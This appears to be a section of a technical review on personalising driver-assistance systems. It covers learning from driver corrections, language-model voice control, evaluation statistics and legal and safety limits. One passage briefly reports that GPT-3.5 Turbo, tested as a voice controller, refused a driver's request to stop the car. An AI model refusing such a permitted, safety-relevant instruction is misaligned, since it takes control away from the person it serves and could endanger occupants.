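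In a study with 50 participants, 76 per cent nevertheless preferred the personalised model on one route and 72 per cent on the other. They may have preferred it simply because it drove better. On the Person2Drive routes, fine-tuning raised the general driving score from 58.2 to 70.1, while the success rate barely changed (from 98.9 to 98.4 per cent). A comparison with a model fine-tuned for somebody else would have shown whether the personalisation mattered.

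Dong and colleagues compared fine-tuning a model for each driver with fine-tuning one for each driving style. They fine-tuned separate models on aggressive, normal and conservative driving, then matched each driver to the model with the most similar style. The style models scored between 0.612 and 0.617, well below the 0.680 for individual fine-tuning. But they also scored below the base model without fine-tuning, which suggests that something other than the coarse classes lowered their scores.

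Safety is hard to judge from these tests. On the more difficult Bench2Drive routes, the success rate rose from 13.3 to 15.5 per cent with personalisation, so there was no visible harm. But the model still failed on most routes, which makes the result weak evidence of how fine-tuning would affect a product that rarely fails.

The Person2Drive participants drove by hand, but in the example driver's 40 hours of assisted driving, the assistant chose most of the path. Fine-tuning on the full recordings would therefore mainly teach the network to copy itself, even though the 40 commutes in each direction would otherwise seem ideal material. A maker would have to use the driver's manual trips, or train only on the moments around voluntary interventions.

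### Requests in words and remembered trips

Systems built on language models let the driver describe a preference instead of demonstrating it. Talk2Drive, an early one tested in a real car, turns speech into text and passes it to a language model, which selects or writes a short program to control the car. *LLM4AD* (2024) reports that Talk2Drive cut the takeover rate by between 56.3 and 100 per cent, depending on the scenario. Adding a memory of the driver's history lowered the rate by up to 65.2 per cent compared with the same system without memory. Wang and colleagues point out that these were simple junction and parking scenarios with little other traffic.

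The same research group at Purdue University then moved the model into the car. *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with about 9 billion parameters, compressed to fit on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The model takes a camera image and a request such as "go faster" or "I feel uncomfortable", and outputs six settings for the controllers that make the car follow its planned path and speed.

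Each driver has a separate memory. After a trip, the driver can comment on the ride, and the system stores the request, a description of the scene, the six settings and the comment. When the driver makes a new request, the system looks up the most similar earlier requests and gives their records to the model. A driver who once found the response to "go faster" too abrupt can get a gentler one the next time.

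Seven people tested the system on a track without knowing whether it or a standard controller was driving. The takeover rate for indirect requests fell from 36.1 to 8.3 per cent, the 76.9 per cent reduction in the paper's headline. It fell by 71.4 per cent for direct requests and by 50 per cent for those in between. These percentages are based on small counts. They match a fall from 13 takeovers in 36 trips to 3 for indirect requests, and from 24 in 105 to 7 overall. The standard controller did not respond to requests, so the comparison mainly shows that passengers take over less when the car does what they ask.

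A smaller test with three people isolated the effect of the memory. They took over on 44.4 per cent of trips with the standard controller, 24.4 per cent with the language model alone and 6.7 per cent with the memory added. The drop from 24.4 to 6.7 per cent is direct evidence that stored feedback helps, though the sample is very small.

The on-board model took 1.6 seconds on average to respond, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 44 metres. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, found longer delays when they reran Talk2Drive without its memory, using four language models and 30 spoken commands. The time from speech to action averaged 1.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3.1 with GPT-5.2 and 3.7 with Claude Opus 4.5. The slowest response with Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 105 seconds.

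Some of the errors were worse than the delays. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused a request to stop the car. In another run, the speech recogniser returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the system selected a change to the left lane. Feakins and colleagues set out to learn whether such failures can happen, not how often they do, and newer models may well do better. A delay of a few seconds matters much less if the model only updates a stored preference for later and the driver keeps immediate control through the pedals.

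*RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces text records with a grid of 15 cells around the car, each holding a risk level from 0 to 3. Grids can be matched exactly, whereas text searches can miss small differences between scenes that matter for safety. To teach the system a style, a person reviews the grid and the proposed action at each step, and names a better action if there is one. The system stores each correction as a rule, such as accelerating when the risk in front is below 0.6. It applies these personal rules only when the overall risk is below 0.75.

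About 20 such steps produced a "Sporty" style in a motorway simulator. The average speed rose from 16.9 to 19.4 metres a second, but the share of runs without a collision fell from 100 to 80 per cent, even though personal rules applied only at low risk. This is probably because accelerating while the road is clear brings the car into dangerous situations sooner and at higher speed, and switching the rule off at that point is too late.

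*A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) connects a language model to Apollo, an open-source driving system. The model classifies a request as aggressive, normal or conservative, and each style has three sets of planner settings for different intensities. Before deciding, the model receives the three most similar requests from a collection of labelled examples. Adding these examples raised average accuracy on indirect requests from 71.8 to 82.0 per cent across seven language models.

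The system retrieves example requests from a collection shared by everyone and written by other language models, not from a record of the individual driver. The settings produced different driving, with average lane changes lasting from 2.5 seconds in the aggressive style to 6.2 seconds in the conservative one. But the intensities didn't all work as intended, since the car changed lanes more slowly at the strongest aggressive setting than at the weakest. Bi and colleagues have not yet tested with drivers whether the styles match what people want.

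### What the driver has to supply

None of these systems learns online from the pedal presses and set-speed changes of ordinary assisted driving.

| System | What it needs from the driver | What changes during use |
|---|---|---|
| StyleDrive (Hao and colleagues) | A style label | Nothing |
| Drive My Way (Wang and colleagues) | A questionnaire, plus spoken instructions if wanted | Nothing lasting |
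| Person2Drive (Dong and colleagues) | About an hour of manual driving in a study | Nothing until the next fine-tuning |
| On-board model (Cui and colleagues) | Spoken requests and comments after trips | The driver's memory, after each trip with a comment |
| RESPOND (Chen and colleagues) | A session of about 20 step-by-step answers | The driver's rules, after each answer |
| Lane-change framework (Bi and colleagues) | A request in words | The current style only |

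The on-board model comes closest to learning from ordinary use, because people could make requests and comments on any trip. But it searches its memory by the wording of the request, so a driver who corrects the car without speaking gets no benefit from it. A carmaker could create the records automatically, such as a record that the driver sped up from 40 to 48 km/h when leaving a roundabout with no car ahead. The system would then have to search by situation rather than by request. The example driver's roughly 630 usable corrections would fill such a memory. Someone would first have to show, though, that a language model responds to the records consistently.

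A simpler option is to train the shared network with a few understandable numbers as inputs, such as the preferred time gap and acceleration. The methods for estimating preference weights could then update those numbers after each correction without changing the network. Surmann and colleagues' method already accepts such numbers, but it performed poorly compared with Drive My Way, possibly because preferences for speed and comfort alone describe a driver too coarsely.

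## How many hours it takes, and whether the result carries over

The example driver's car could start changing its speed at one roundabout after three working days, or 3 hours of driving. At the correction rate assumed earlier, learning a single time gap to within about 0.15 seconds would take 20 hours. The time needed to learn a whole driving style can't be estimated yet, because an hour of manual driving barely made a large network drive more like its driver. The studies below measured different things, so their results can't be ranked.

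| What the system learns | Data from each driver | Result | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds at places (Schwager and colleagues) | One or two 3.5-minute drives with corrections | Time on the pedals fell from 22.3% to 12.0% | 43 people, simulator |
| Time gap (Zhao and colleagues) | Manual driving, then pedal corrections in 5-minute runs | Time on the pedals fell by up to 62.8% | 5 people, simulator |
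| Which of four following styles fits (Sheng and colleagues) | 6, 8 or 9 stretches of car-following | Right group for 6 of 7 drivers | Road recordings |
| Lane centring in a bend (Ran and colleagues) | 11 comparisons on average | Predicted 85% of the same answers | 29 people, simulator |
| Acceleration when overtaking (Xu and colleagues) | 140 overtakes | Right curve for 25 of 28 test overtakes | 1 driver, road recordings |
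| Style from a questionnaire (Drive My Way, Wang and colleagues) | A questionnaire | Right style group on 10 of 12 routes | 2 new drivers, simulator |
| Style from driving (Dong and colleagues) | About 66 minutes of manual driving | Style score rose from 0.665 to 0.680 | 50 people, simulator |
| Response to spoken requests (Cui and colleagues) | Requests, and comments after trips | Adding memory cut takeovers from 24.4% to 6.7% of trips | 3 people, test track |
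| Response to spoken requests (Talk2Drive, *LLM4AD*) | Stored history of requests | Adding memory cut the takeover rate from 0.14–0.29 to 0.07 | Real car |

Several rows count events, which are hard to convert into hours. Sheng and colleagues accepted a stretch of car-following only if the car drove at 65 km/h or more and stayed within 120 metres of the vehicle ahead for at least 30 seconds. Six such stretches can add up to as little as 3 minutes, but a driver may take a long time to produce them. A commuter who averages 50 km/h, for example, might need many trips. Of the 85 drivers with usable recordings, 36 had ten stretches or fewer, and the paper doesn't report how many hours of driving it took to record them.

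The short times in the simulator rows also depend on conditions that ordinary driving lacks, such as the empty road that Schwager and colleagues used.

### Recognising a driver and predicting one

A few minutes of data appear less useful in recordings of everyday driving by hundreds of people. In *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) collected recordings from volunteers whose cars carry a windscreen device that runs openpilot, an open-source driving assistant. They removed every stretch in which an assistant was active, which left 975 hours of manual driving from a collection of 4,121 drives, 465 drivers and 115 car models. The car was moving for 581 of those hours. The median driver contributed only 20 minutes of moving, and ten drivers supplied 39 per cent of the total, so the data can show how useful a few minutes are but provide little evidence about 40 hours.

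The researchers first tested whether a network could recognise a driver it had not been trained on. Given five minutes of that person's driving, the network had to match them to one-minute windows from other drives. The researchers scored it by AUROC, the probability that the right driver gets a higher similarity score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best network reached 0.935 and ranked the right driver first 44 per cent of the time, about 33 times the rate expected from guessing.

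Some of this success comes from recognising the car or the road. People mostly drive their own car in the same places, and the situation, speed and car model explained between 29 and 60 per cent of the variation in simple measures of behaviour. To isolate the driver, Wang and colleagues built 14,868 pairs of windows that matched in four respects:

- the car model
- the situation, one of six (following, free driving, bends, stop-and-go, high speed or town)
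- the speed band (below 10, 10 to 20, 20 to 30, or above 30 metres a second)
- the time gap when following (below 1.2, 1.2 to 2, or above 2 seconds)

Half the pairs came from one driver on two different drives, and half from two drivers. The network had to tell which were which.

| Method | AUROC, unmatched | AUROC, matched |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked measures of driving | 0.707 | 0.550 |
| Best network, using the car's signals | 0.935 | 0.811 |
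| Network using only the front video | 0.937 | 0.675 |

So drivers have recognisable habits even when the conditions are the same. The matching isn't perfect, since it fixes the model of car but not the individual car. It also removes some differences that would be useful to a driving assistant. It never pairs someone who always follows 1 second behind the car ahead with someone who always follows 2.5 seconds behind, so the test ignores the clearest difference between them.

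Predicting what a driver will do next proved much harder. From the last five seconds of driving, a model had to predict the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path. One version also received five one-minute examples of the same driver. The researchers measured the gain as

gain = (error without examples − error with examples) / error without examples × 100%

For drivers the model had not been trained on, the gain at a 5-second horizon was 0.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between training runs. An error of 0.500, for example, would fall to 0.496, a difference no driver would notice. By comparison, adding motion features from the front video reduced the error by about 1.5 per cent.

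The gain was also uneven. In a related model that predicts a range of possible futures, the examples lowered the average error for 51 per cent of the 80 new drivers and improved the predicted probabilities for 55 per cent.

When the researchers gave the prediction model the embedding that was best at recognising drivers, the model's error rose by 0.2 per cent. They conclude that recognition and prediction are different abilities, and the way the two are trained suggests why. Training for recognition rewards anything that sets one driver apart, such as a slight unsteadiness at the wheel, even if it has no bearing on when that person brakes. It also pulls all of a driver's windows together, which discards the information prediction needs about how the driver's behaviour changes with the situation. An embedding also has to add something that the last five seconds don't show, and those already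 contain the driver's current speed and gap.

A high recognition score therefore doesn't show that a system has learned what the driver wants; it is more relevant to privacy. The prediction result is also limited, because it concerns manual driving. A system could get only slightly better at predicting manual driving and still please its driver by learning one setting, such as a shorter time gap.

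### Carrying a preference over, one step at a time

A driver's preferences carry over most easily to the same road on another day. At most places in the Porsche road study, a driver either corrected the car on most passes or mostly left it alone, so a few passes are a fair guide to the next one. Each driver drove for only about a week, so the study doesn't show whether these preferences last for months.

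The evidence that the result carries over to new roads is much weaker. The most promising case is the roundabout, where a few of the Porsche drivers nearly always sped up. But Schwager warns that many of these passes may come from the same few roundabouts on each person's commute. If a driver sped up on 19 of 20 passes through only two roundabouts, the data show that driver's preference only at those two. For the large networks, Dong and colleagues recorded four routes per person partly to test on different scenes, but their main text doesn't make clear whether the two test routes were left out of the training data.

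A change in traffic can greatly reduce the benefit. In Zhao and colleagues' simulator, the full system reduced pedal time much less when the car ahead followed a new speed pattern instead of the familiar one, and one driver did worse than before.

Schwager suggests weather, along with mood, as a possible reason why drivers were inconsistent at some places, but did not test this. A car could easily check for an effect of weather by storing the state of the wipers with each pass. Suppose, for illustration, that the example driver passes a bend 40 times and speeds up on 24 of 32 dry passes but only 2 of 8 wet ones. If rain made no difference, a gap that large in this direction would arise by chance only about once in 70 times, so the car should store a separate preference for rain. A smaller difference would take far more than eight wet passes to detect.

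Adapting to trips with a different purpose is harder. The example driver's 40 hours contain only commutes, so they can't show how this person wants to be driven on holiday with children in the back. Li Auto observed that people drive differently with their family, which suggests that the car should at first drive much like the base system on such trips and learn the driver's preferences for them separately.

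DriveDNA directly tests only one kind of transfer, to another car, and it tests only whether the driver can still be recognised. Seven drivers had enough data in at least two car models. When the network learned a driver in one car and had to recognise them in another, Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.816 within one car. With so few people, the ranges of uncertainty overlap widely (0.64 to 0.86 and 0.74 to 0.90). The car model could be identified from the steering-wheel angle at 2.3 times the rate of guessing, but from the curvature of the car's path no better than guessing. This suggests that a preference stored as a gap in seconds or an acceleration in metres per second squared should transfer better than one stored as a pedal position.

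An update to the base system can make a learned preference wrong even if the driver hasn't changed. IT之家 reports that Tesla's speed profiles drive differently from one version to the next, so this could easily happen. Whether the preference carries over depends largely on whether the car stores a target or a difference from the default. Suppose the old version takes a roundabout at 30 km/h, the driver wants 36, and the new version takes it at 34. A car that stored "6 km/h faster" will now take it at 40, while one that stored 36 will still take it at 36. A time gap stored in seconds also carries over, but preference weights may not, because their effect depends on how the new planner calculates and scales its features.

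Before an update, a maker could run the new version on each driver's stored corrections and compare the speeds it would choose with those the driver asked for. The car can delete a stored preference where the new version already does what the driver wanted. This check covers only the places and situations where the driver made corrections, so the car should also treat its remaining estimates as less certain for the first few weeks.

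### One general rule or many local ones

If a driver speeds up in several bends, the car can raise its speed in all bends or only in those. Schwager distinguishes four changes: for all drivers everywhere, for one driver everywhere, for all drivers at one place, and for one driver at one place. The procedure tries them in that order and moves to a narrower change when the corrections are too inconsistent for the broader one. Starting broad makes sense because a general rule can be based on evidence from every road and also works on new ones.

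The road study shows that a broad rule rarely fits. The table gives the share of passes on which the 17 drivers corrected the speed, counting only passes where traffic allowed a correction. The last two columns count the drivers who made the same kind of correction on at least 80 per cent of passes, and those who made each kind on at most 5 per cent.

| Situation | Passes | Sped up | Slowed down | Drivers at 80% or more | Drivers at 5% or less |
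|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 2,463 | 34.2% | 3.2% | 2 | 1 |
| Rising speed limit | 1,028 | 27.0% | 0% | 1 | 3 |
| Falling speed limit | 956 | 19.7% | 0% | 1 | 8 |
| Roundabout | 362 | 66.3% | 1.4% | 7 | 3 |
| Curve | 807 | 15.9% | 3.0% | 0 | 7 |
| Turn | 528 | 17.8% | 12.3% | 1 | 0 |

The eight drivers who almost never correct the car where the speed limit falls need no change there, and a general rule might suit the seven who nearly always speed up in roundabouts. Most drivers fall between these extremes, so a general rule would be wrong for them at many places.

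Even 80 per cent may be too low a threshold. One driver sped up on every pass through a roundabout, which clearly supports a general rule. In turns, the same driver sped up on 81 per cent of passes but braked on 13 per cent. A rule to drive faster in turns would have made the car worse on about one turn in eight, where this driver already found it too fast. Schwager therefore recommends a threshold of 90 to 100 per cent.

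The car doesn't have to choose one or the other. It can use the general rule as a prior for each new place and let local corrections gradually replace it. Suppose a driver wants roundabouts 6 km/h faster on average, the wish varies between roundabouts with an SD of 4 km/h, and each correction measures it with an error SD of 5 km/h (all illustrative). After n corrections at one roundabout, the local evidence gets the weight

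n/5² / (n/5² + 1/4²)

The driver's corrections at one place get a weight of 39 per cent after one correction, 66 per cent after three and 86 per cent after ten. If the driver brings the car back to its original speed three times at one roundabout, the stored increase there falls from 6 to about 2 km/h. For a driver whose preferred increase varies by only 1 km/h between roundabouts, the same three corrections would get a weight of 11 per cent, and the increase would stay above 5 km/h. The more a driver's preference varies between places, the less weight a general rule should get, but the car can estimate this variation only after the driver has corrected it at several places of the same kind.

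### Judging whether it worked

Personalisation is meant to please the driver, so tests should measure whether the driver is more satisfied and has to intervene less. Schwager and colleagues criticise earlier work for generally scoring instead how well a model mimics manual driving, which many people don't want copied exactly.

A maker should measure both interventions and satisfaction, because neither is enough by itself. Interventions can fall because the driver has given up or stopped using the assistant on difficult roads, so the maker should also record how much of each trip the driver leaves to the assistant. Satisfaction can rise while the driver sees no improvement in the number of interventions. In the simulator study, nearly everyone rated the learned speed profile higher, but only 29 of the 43 people were happier with how often they had to intervene.

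Takeover counts need filtering. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using factory assistants or openpilot. To isolate those that happened while the driver kept to the lane or followed another car, they removed planned turns and lane changes, stops at red lights and stop signs, and unclear cases, which left 6,206, or 38 per cent. With an unfiltered count, a driver whose new route has more junctions would appear to like the assistant less. Many of the 6,206 were reactions to traffic, so a test of preferences would need further filtering.

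In 2,031 of the takeovers in their recordings, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistant switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. A test for lost safety margins that stops recording when the assistant switches off would therefore miss the closest moment in most such cases.

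The order of the versions should be random, which the short sessions of the simulator study didn't allow. There is more time in a customer's own car, which could learn for a few weeks, freeze what it has learned, and then choose at random each day between the learned and base versions without telling the driver which is active. Adding another driver's learned settings as a third version would show whether this driver's settings suit them in particular or are better for everyone.

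Measuring improvement only at the places where the system has changed its behaviour exaggerates the benefit. If a driver speeds up at random on half of all passes, a system that selects places with at least two corrections in the first three passes will pick places where the correction rate on those passes averages 75 per cent. On later passes the rate will return to 50 per cent, an apparent improvement of a third, even if the system does nothing. A fairer test would select 20 such places, change the system's behaviour at ten chosen at random, and compare the two groups.

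To find out whether a preference carries over, the maker has to test it on roads that weren't used for learning. Splitting one commute into random minutes is not enough, because a model tested on the same streets can succeed by remembering them. DriveDNA's video network shows this problem. When Wang and colleagues compared only drivers of the same car model, the score of the network that used the car's signals fell to 0.887, but the video network's score rose to 0.962 because the drivers still drove in different places.

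The test data should also stay the same from one run to the next. In an early version of DriveDNA, each repetition changed the test drives as well as the randomness in training, and one measure of the benefit from personalisation was 1.16, 0.05 and 0.67 in three runs. With the test drives fixed, the same three training runs gave 0.07, 0.07 and 0.17, so most of the apparent benefit had come from the choice of test drives.

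### Before and after, for one driver

A single driver's count varies by chance as well. Suppose the example driver uses the base version for 20 hours and the learned version for the next 20, and makes two voluntary interventions an hour at first. (The numbers are illustrative, and far below the 21 an hour in the Porsche study.) That gives 40 interventions before the change. If interventions occur independently, the variance of each count is about equal to the count itself, and the difference can be judged by

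z = (before − after) / √(before + after)

If nothing has really changed, z lies outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5 per cent of the time.

| After 20 more hours | Fall | z |
|---|---|---|
| 32 interventions | 20% | 0.9 |
| 28 interventions | 30% | 1.5 |
| 24 interventions | 40% | 2.0 |
| 20 interventions | 50% | 2.6 |

The test can't distinguish a fall from 40 to 28 from chance, though it can distinguish a fall to 20. For an 80 per cent probability of detecting a real 30 per cent improvement, it would need about 74 hours with each version, nearly four times what the example driver's 40 hours allow.

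More frequent interventions make the test more sensitive. At the Porsche rate, 20 hours would contain about 413 voluntary interventions, and a 13 per cent fall would be enough to reach a z of 2. This favours testing early, while the driver still corrects the car often.

But real interventions aren't independent. One annoying slowdown can produce four presses of the accelerator, and a driver in a hurry corrects the car all morning. If such clusters double the variance, z shrinks by a factor of 1.4, and even the fall from 40 to 20 interventions gives a z of only 1.8. The maker should count a burst of presses as one intervention and compare whole days rather than single presses.

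A maker with many customers can find out much sooner whether adaptation helps on average. If 100 drivers each go from about 40 interventions to about 28, the average improvement is clear, provided that the order was random. The maker still wouldn't know which cars had learned their drivers' preferences and which had fewer interventions by chance.

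## Limits on what the system may learn

The car can learn something unacceptable even as interventions fall and the driver becomes more satisfied. A driver who likes to do 65 km/h in a 50 km/h zone will stop pressing the accelerator once the car does 65 on its own, and both measures will improve. The cyclists and pedestrians on that road bear the extra risk but have no way to correct the car.

Because InnoDrive keeps to the legal speed limit, most of the example driver's expected corrections on straight roads would probably be requests to exceed it. These requests could make up nearly half of all voluntary corrections. A system that keeps to the law has to ignore them, however consistent they are.

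### Free, bounded and fixed behaviours

For most behaviours, how much the car may learn depends on who could be hurt if it learns something wrong and whether the law allows a choice. If a mistake would only delay the driver or make them less comfortable, the car can learn freely. If it would reduce somebody else's safety margin, the car should learn only within bounds that the maker has tested. The car shouldn't learn at all if the law allows no choice or the behaviour protects people from the driver's own mistakes.

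| Behaviour | Treatment | Reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Free | A bad choice costs the driver a few minutes |
| Parking place | Free | Legal spaces only, so never a bay reserved for disabled people |
| Gentler acceleration | Free | Other drivers lose little time |
| Time gap | Bounded | A short gap leaves less room to stop |
| Speed up to the limit | Bounded | Bends, rain and crossings need a lower maximum |
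| Braking point | Bounded | Late braking leaves little room for error |
| Lane-change readiness | Bounded | Drivers in the next lane have to make room |
| Lane position | Bounded | Moving over brings the car closer to cyclists or oncoming traffic |
| Speed above the limit | Fixed | It is illegal, and others bear the risk |
| Red lights, stop signs, right of way | Fixed | Other people rely on them |
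| Emergency braking, attention monitoring | Fixed | They are there for moments when the driver is wrong or distracted |

For the bounded behaviours, the car can learn a longer gap or a lower speed quickly, because these changes rarely harm anyone. It should need more evidence to learn a shorter gap or a higher speed. Otherwise a classifier like Schwager's, which misses far more requests to slow down than to speed up, would gradually make every car drive faster.

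European approval rules already treat a driver's choice to go slower than the speed limit differently from a choice to go faster. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers level 2 assistants. When the speed limit changes, the car keeps the maximum speed set by the driver if it is below both the old and the new limit. If the new limit is lower than the car's current maximum, the car has to slow to the new limit.

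The same regulation already sets some limits. While keeping its lane, a passenger car may normally corner at a sideways acceleration of up to 3 m/s². The highest speed in a bend is the square root of that acceleration times the bend's radius, so for a radius of 100 metres it is 62 km/h. Taking the bend at 70 km/h would require 3.8 m/s², so the place memory should stop at 62 km/h even if the driver keeps pressing for 70. The regulation sets no minimum time gap, but the car must either display the gap setting permanently or tell the driver, on first use in each drive, if it is below 2 seconds. The 1.34 seconds learned in the earlier example could therefore be acceptable if the car informs the driver and national law allows it.

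A small speed offset is the hardest case to classify as permitted or forbidden. Suppose traffic in a 50 km/h zone flows at 55. A car that holds to 50 causes a queue and provokes overtaking, and its driver may well switch the assistant off. But a learned offset still applies after the traffic has thinned out and a child is crossing. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s² (illustrative figures), a car doing 50 stops in 28 metres, while a car doing 55 is still travelling at 28 km/h at that point.

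On a motorway without pedestrians the case for an offset is better, but it is still illegal. UNECE forbids makers to let the driver set a default offset above the detected limit. The driver may raise the maximum speed by hand, and the car must then show a signal when it exceeds the limit. This seems the right compromise, since the driver has to make the choice again after the limit falls. A car that learned the offset from pedal presses would evade the ban, because it would end up driving the same way. (The percentage offset in Tesla's Dutch manual is hard to reconcile with this rule, unless the authorities approved those cars on other terms.)

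### Two cancels at a speed camera

FSD version 15 can slow down when it detects a speed camera. According to the release notes in Teslarati, the driver cancels the slowdown by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster speed profile. If the driver cancels twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and doesn't slow down there again. To undo this, the driver has to delete the camera from a list of saved locations in the car's service menu.

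There are good reasons to let drivers teach this. The car may react to a camera that covers a different road, or brake when it is already within the limit and surprise the driver behind. Personalisation should spare the driver from pressing the accelerator at the same false alarm every morning. The editable list is also a strength.

The objection is that the slowdown matters most when the car would otherwise pass the camera above the limit. In that case, a driver who presses a pedal twice in a moment of impatience permanently instructs the car to speed at a place the authorities chose to monitor, perhaps because of earlier crashes. The notes don't mention an expiry date for the instruction or a check for whether the speed limit has since changed.

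The driver may not even have meant it. Suppose that on each pass there is a 5 per cent chance of cancelling by accident, and that the count never resets. (The 5 per cent is illustrative, and the notes don't cover resets.) The probability of at least two accidental cancels in 20 passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.26

The example driver would pass a camera on the way to work 40 times, which raises the probability to 60 per cent. Small changes to the rule make a large difference:

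| The car saves the camera after | By accident within 20 passes | By accident within 40 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Two cancels at any time | 26% | 60% |
| Three cancels at any time | 8% | 32% |
| Two cancels on consecutive passes | 4% | 9% |

Requiring consecutive passes costs a determined driver nothing, since the car still learns on the second pass.

A driver can press the accelerator on purpose and still cancel by accident, since more than a third of the accelerator presses in the Porsche study didn't express a preference. If two people share the car, two cancels may come from different drivers. In version 14 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla asked drivers to choose a reason from a menu after each takeover: Parking, Navigation, Critical or Other. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that the menu irritated many owners so much that they always chose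 Critical, and that version 15 no longer shows it. The answers were poor evidence, but without them the car has to infer the reason entirely from the driving.

A safer version of the rule would let the driver teach the car not to slow below the speed limit at a camera, but would not let the driver teach it to ignore the limit. The car could also ask the driver to confirm the entry once, when parked, and delete it if the limit changes.

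### Less monitoring in the faster profiles

Version 15 also relaxes the camera-based check that the driver is watching the road. The release notes list "decreasing strictness in higher speed driver profiles" but give no times. The strictness depends on the profile the driver chooses, not on anything the car learns from the driver, so somebody who picks a faster profile to get quicker lane changes is also monitored less strictly.

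Fewer warnings can have a benefit. *Konec nadležnih opozoril?* (2026), an article on the Slovenian news site Siol, reports a survey by the British research centre Thatcham Research in which 82 per cent of drivers felt safer with assistance systems, but nearly a quarter found them annoying. Many switch such systems off every time they start the car. People who choose a fast profile might also watch the road more closely, though the release notes offer no evidence of this.

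The case against relaxing the check is stronger, because a faster car covers more ground while its driver looks away. UNECE requires a warning after at most 5 seconds of looking away at any speed above 10 km/h. In that time a car travels 69 metres at 50 km/h and 181 metres at 130. To warn the driver within the same 69 metres at 130 km/h, the car would have to react after 1.9 seconds. If strictness varies with speed at all, it should therefore increase. The regulation also requires a more urgent warning within another 3 seconds, and the car must begin to stop itself no more than 10 seconds after that. A driver can thus be inattentive for 18 seconds before the car has to act. (Drivers also tend to check less as they come to trust an assistant, which is a further reason not to let them train the monitoring away.)

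Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their European safety ratings, wants warnings to adapt to how attentive the driver is at that moment. Its technical director for assistance systems, Adriano Palao, argues in 4troxoi, a Greek car magazine, that lane-keeping assistance should step in only when monitoring detects a loss of attention, and that adjusting the air conditioning shouldn't set off an alarm. Such a system doesn't carry over earlier attention readings, so a driver who is alert today still gets the full warnings when tired tomorrow, whereas a stored preference for fewer warnings would reduce them even then. Euro NCAP is also starting to test cars on public roads in 2026, over about 1,930 kilometres in at least three countries. A new test car won't show how the same model behaves after a year with an impatient owner, so the testers would also need cars with their adaptive settings at the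 limits of what is permitted.

### Safeguards inside the car

The simplest safeguard is a hard bound on every learned number, which the car applies after each update. It works well for one number at a time but can miss dangerous combinations. As an illustration, take two cars travelling at 108 km/h, and suppose the first brakes at 6 m/s². The second reacts after half a second and brakes at its own preferred maximum. It then needs a gap of

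reaction distance + own braking distance − braking distance of the car ahead

The minimum following gap has to depend on the braking the system has learned. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the one in front brakes to a stop. To avoid a collision, the second car needs a gap of 30 metres, or 1 second, if it brakes at 5 m/s², and 52.5 metres, or 1.75 seconds, if it brakes at 4 m/s². A gap of 1.2 seconds is therefore enough with the firmer braking, while the gentler braking is safe with a gap of 1.8 seconds. If a driver has taught the car both the 1.2-second gap and the gentler braking, it will hit the car ahead unless something overrides the preference.

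A planner that rejects unsafe actions can deal with such combinations because it checks the whole manoeuvre, but how well it protects the driver depends on what it treats as a constraint. The lane-change planner by Hu and colleagues treats the zone it learned from takeovers and the front wheels' steering limits as constraints. It includes the distances to the car ahead and to the car in the target lane only in its cost function, whose weights change after each takeover, so the driver can change the safety margins without meaning to. The learned zone also reflects where the driver felt safe, which is not always where the car is safe. The planner should therefore also enforce a fixed minimum distance that no takeover can change. Any such check works only if the car detects the other vehicle.

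Emergency braking should run separately from everything the car learns. UNECE requires it in every car with a level 2 assistant and forbids the assistant from suppressing it. But emergency braking acts only when a collision is imminent, so it can't prevent the car from speeding past a school or crossing an empty junction on red. By the time something is in the way, it may be too late to stop.

Slow updates limit the damage from a bad week. If the time gap may shrink by at most 0.05 seconds a week, going from 1.8 to 1.3 seconds takes at least ten weeks, and a few hurried mornings have little effect. But drivers notice a slow drift less easily than a sudden change. Changes towards caution can take effect at once.

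The car can also test new settings before using them, by replaying recorded trips and calculating what it would have done with them. This catches gross errors, such as when Schwager's early algorithm moved an acceleration into a left turn. It is less useful for predicting how other road users would respond, because those in the recording were reacting to the old behaviour. Also, 40 hours of commuting contain few dangerous moments to replay.

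In case something still goes wrong, the car should keep the last few sets of preferences, let the driver return to the base system with one command, and revert automatically after signs of trouble. Those signs are hard to interpret in one car. An increase from one to two emergency brakings in 40 hours could easily be chance, so the maker has to look for patterns across many cars with similar settings. A reset can also surprise a driver who has grown used to the learned behaviour, so the car should announce it.

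### Testing a car that differs for every driver

A maker can test the range within which every customer's version must lie, even though it can't test each version. Suppose the car learns eight numbers, each with a minimum and a maximum. Setting each number to one of its two limits gives 2⁸ = 256 versions. Testing each of these as much as Li Auto tested its shared versions in half a year would cost about 5 billion yuan. At the same price per kilometre, testing each for 100,000 kilometres, concentrated on difficult situations, would cost 12.8 million yuan, less than Li Auto spent on those shared versions.

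The maker should also test random combinations of settings from inside the range, because the extremes aren't always the worst. A car with a moderate lane-change setting may hesitate halfway, while a very cautious setting never starts the change and a very aggressive one finishes it quickly. If 3,000 random pairs of settings and traffic situations produce no failure, the maker can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one pair in a thousand fails. That limit is still far too high for a car that meets thousands of situations a week, so the maker also needs a search that deliberately looks for failures. The tests should give more weight to the fast end of the range, because real drivers may cluster there.

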